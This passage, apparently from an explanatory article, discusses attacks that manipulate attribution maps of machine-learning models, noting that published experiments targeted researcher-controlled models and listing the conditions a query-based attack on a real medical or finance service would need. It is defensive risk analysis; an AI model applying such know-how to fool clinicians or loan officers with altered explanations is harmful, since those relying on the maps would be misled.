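Vitrack Tamam and colleagues name healthcare, finance and cybersecurity as fields at risk, but they ran their experiments on standard image collections. *DARE* used real hospital records but did not involve a hospital system. In all the attack experiments above, researchers attacked models they controlled.

Besides a vulnerable model, a query-based attack on a real service would need the service to return an attribution map for any input, allow thousands of submissions, and later accept the altered file as a genuine scan or application. Some services may meet these conditions, and attacks that use the fixed word lists need no queries.

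Research papers on attack methods are also a poor record of incidents, so they don't show whether anyone has used such an attack in practice. The victim might not notice an attack, since a clinician or loan officer normally sees only one map and has no unaltered version to compare it with.
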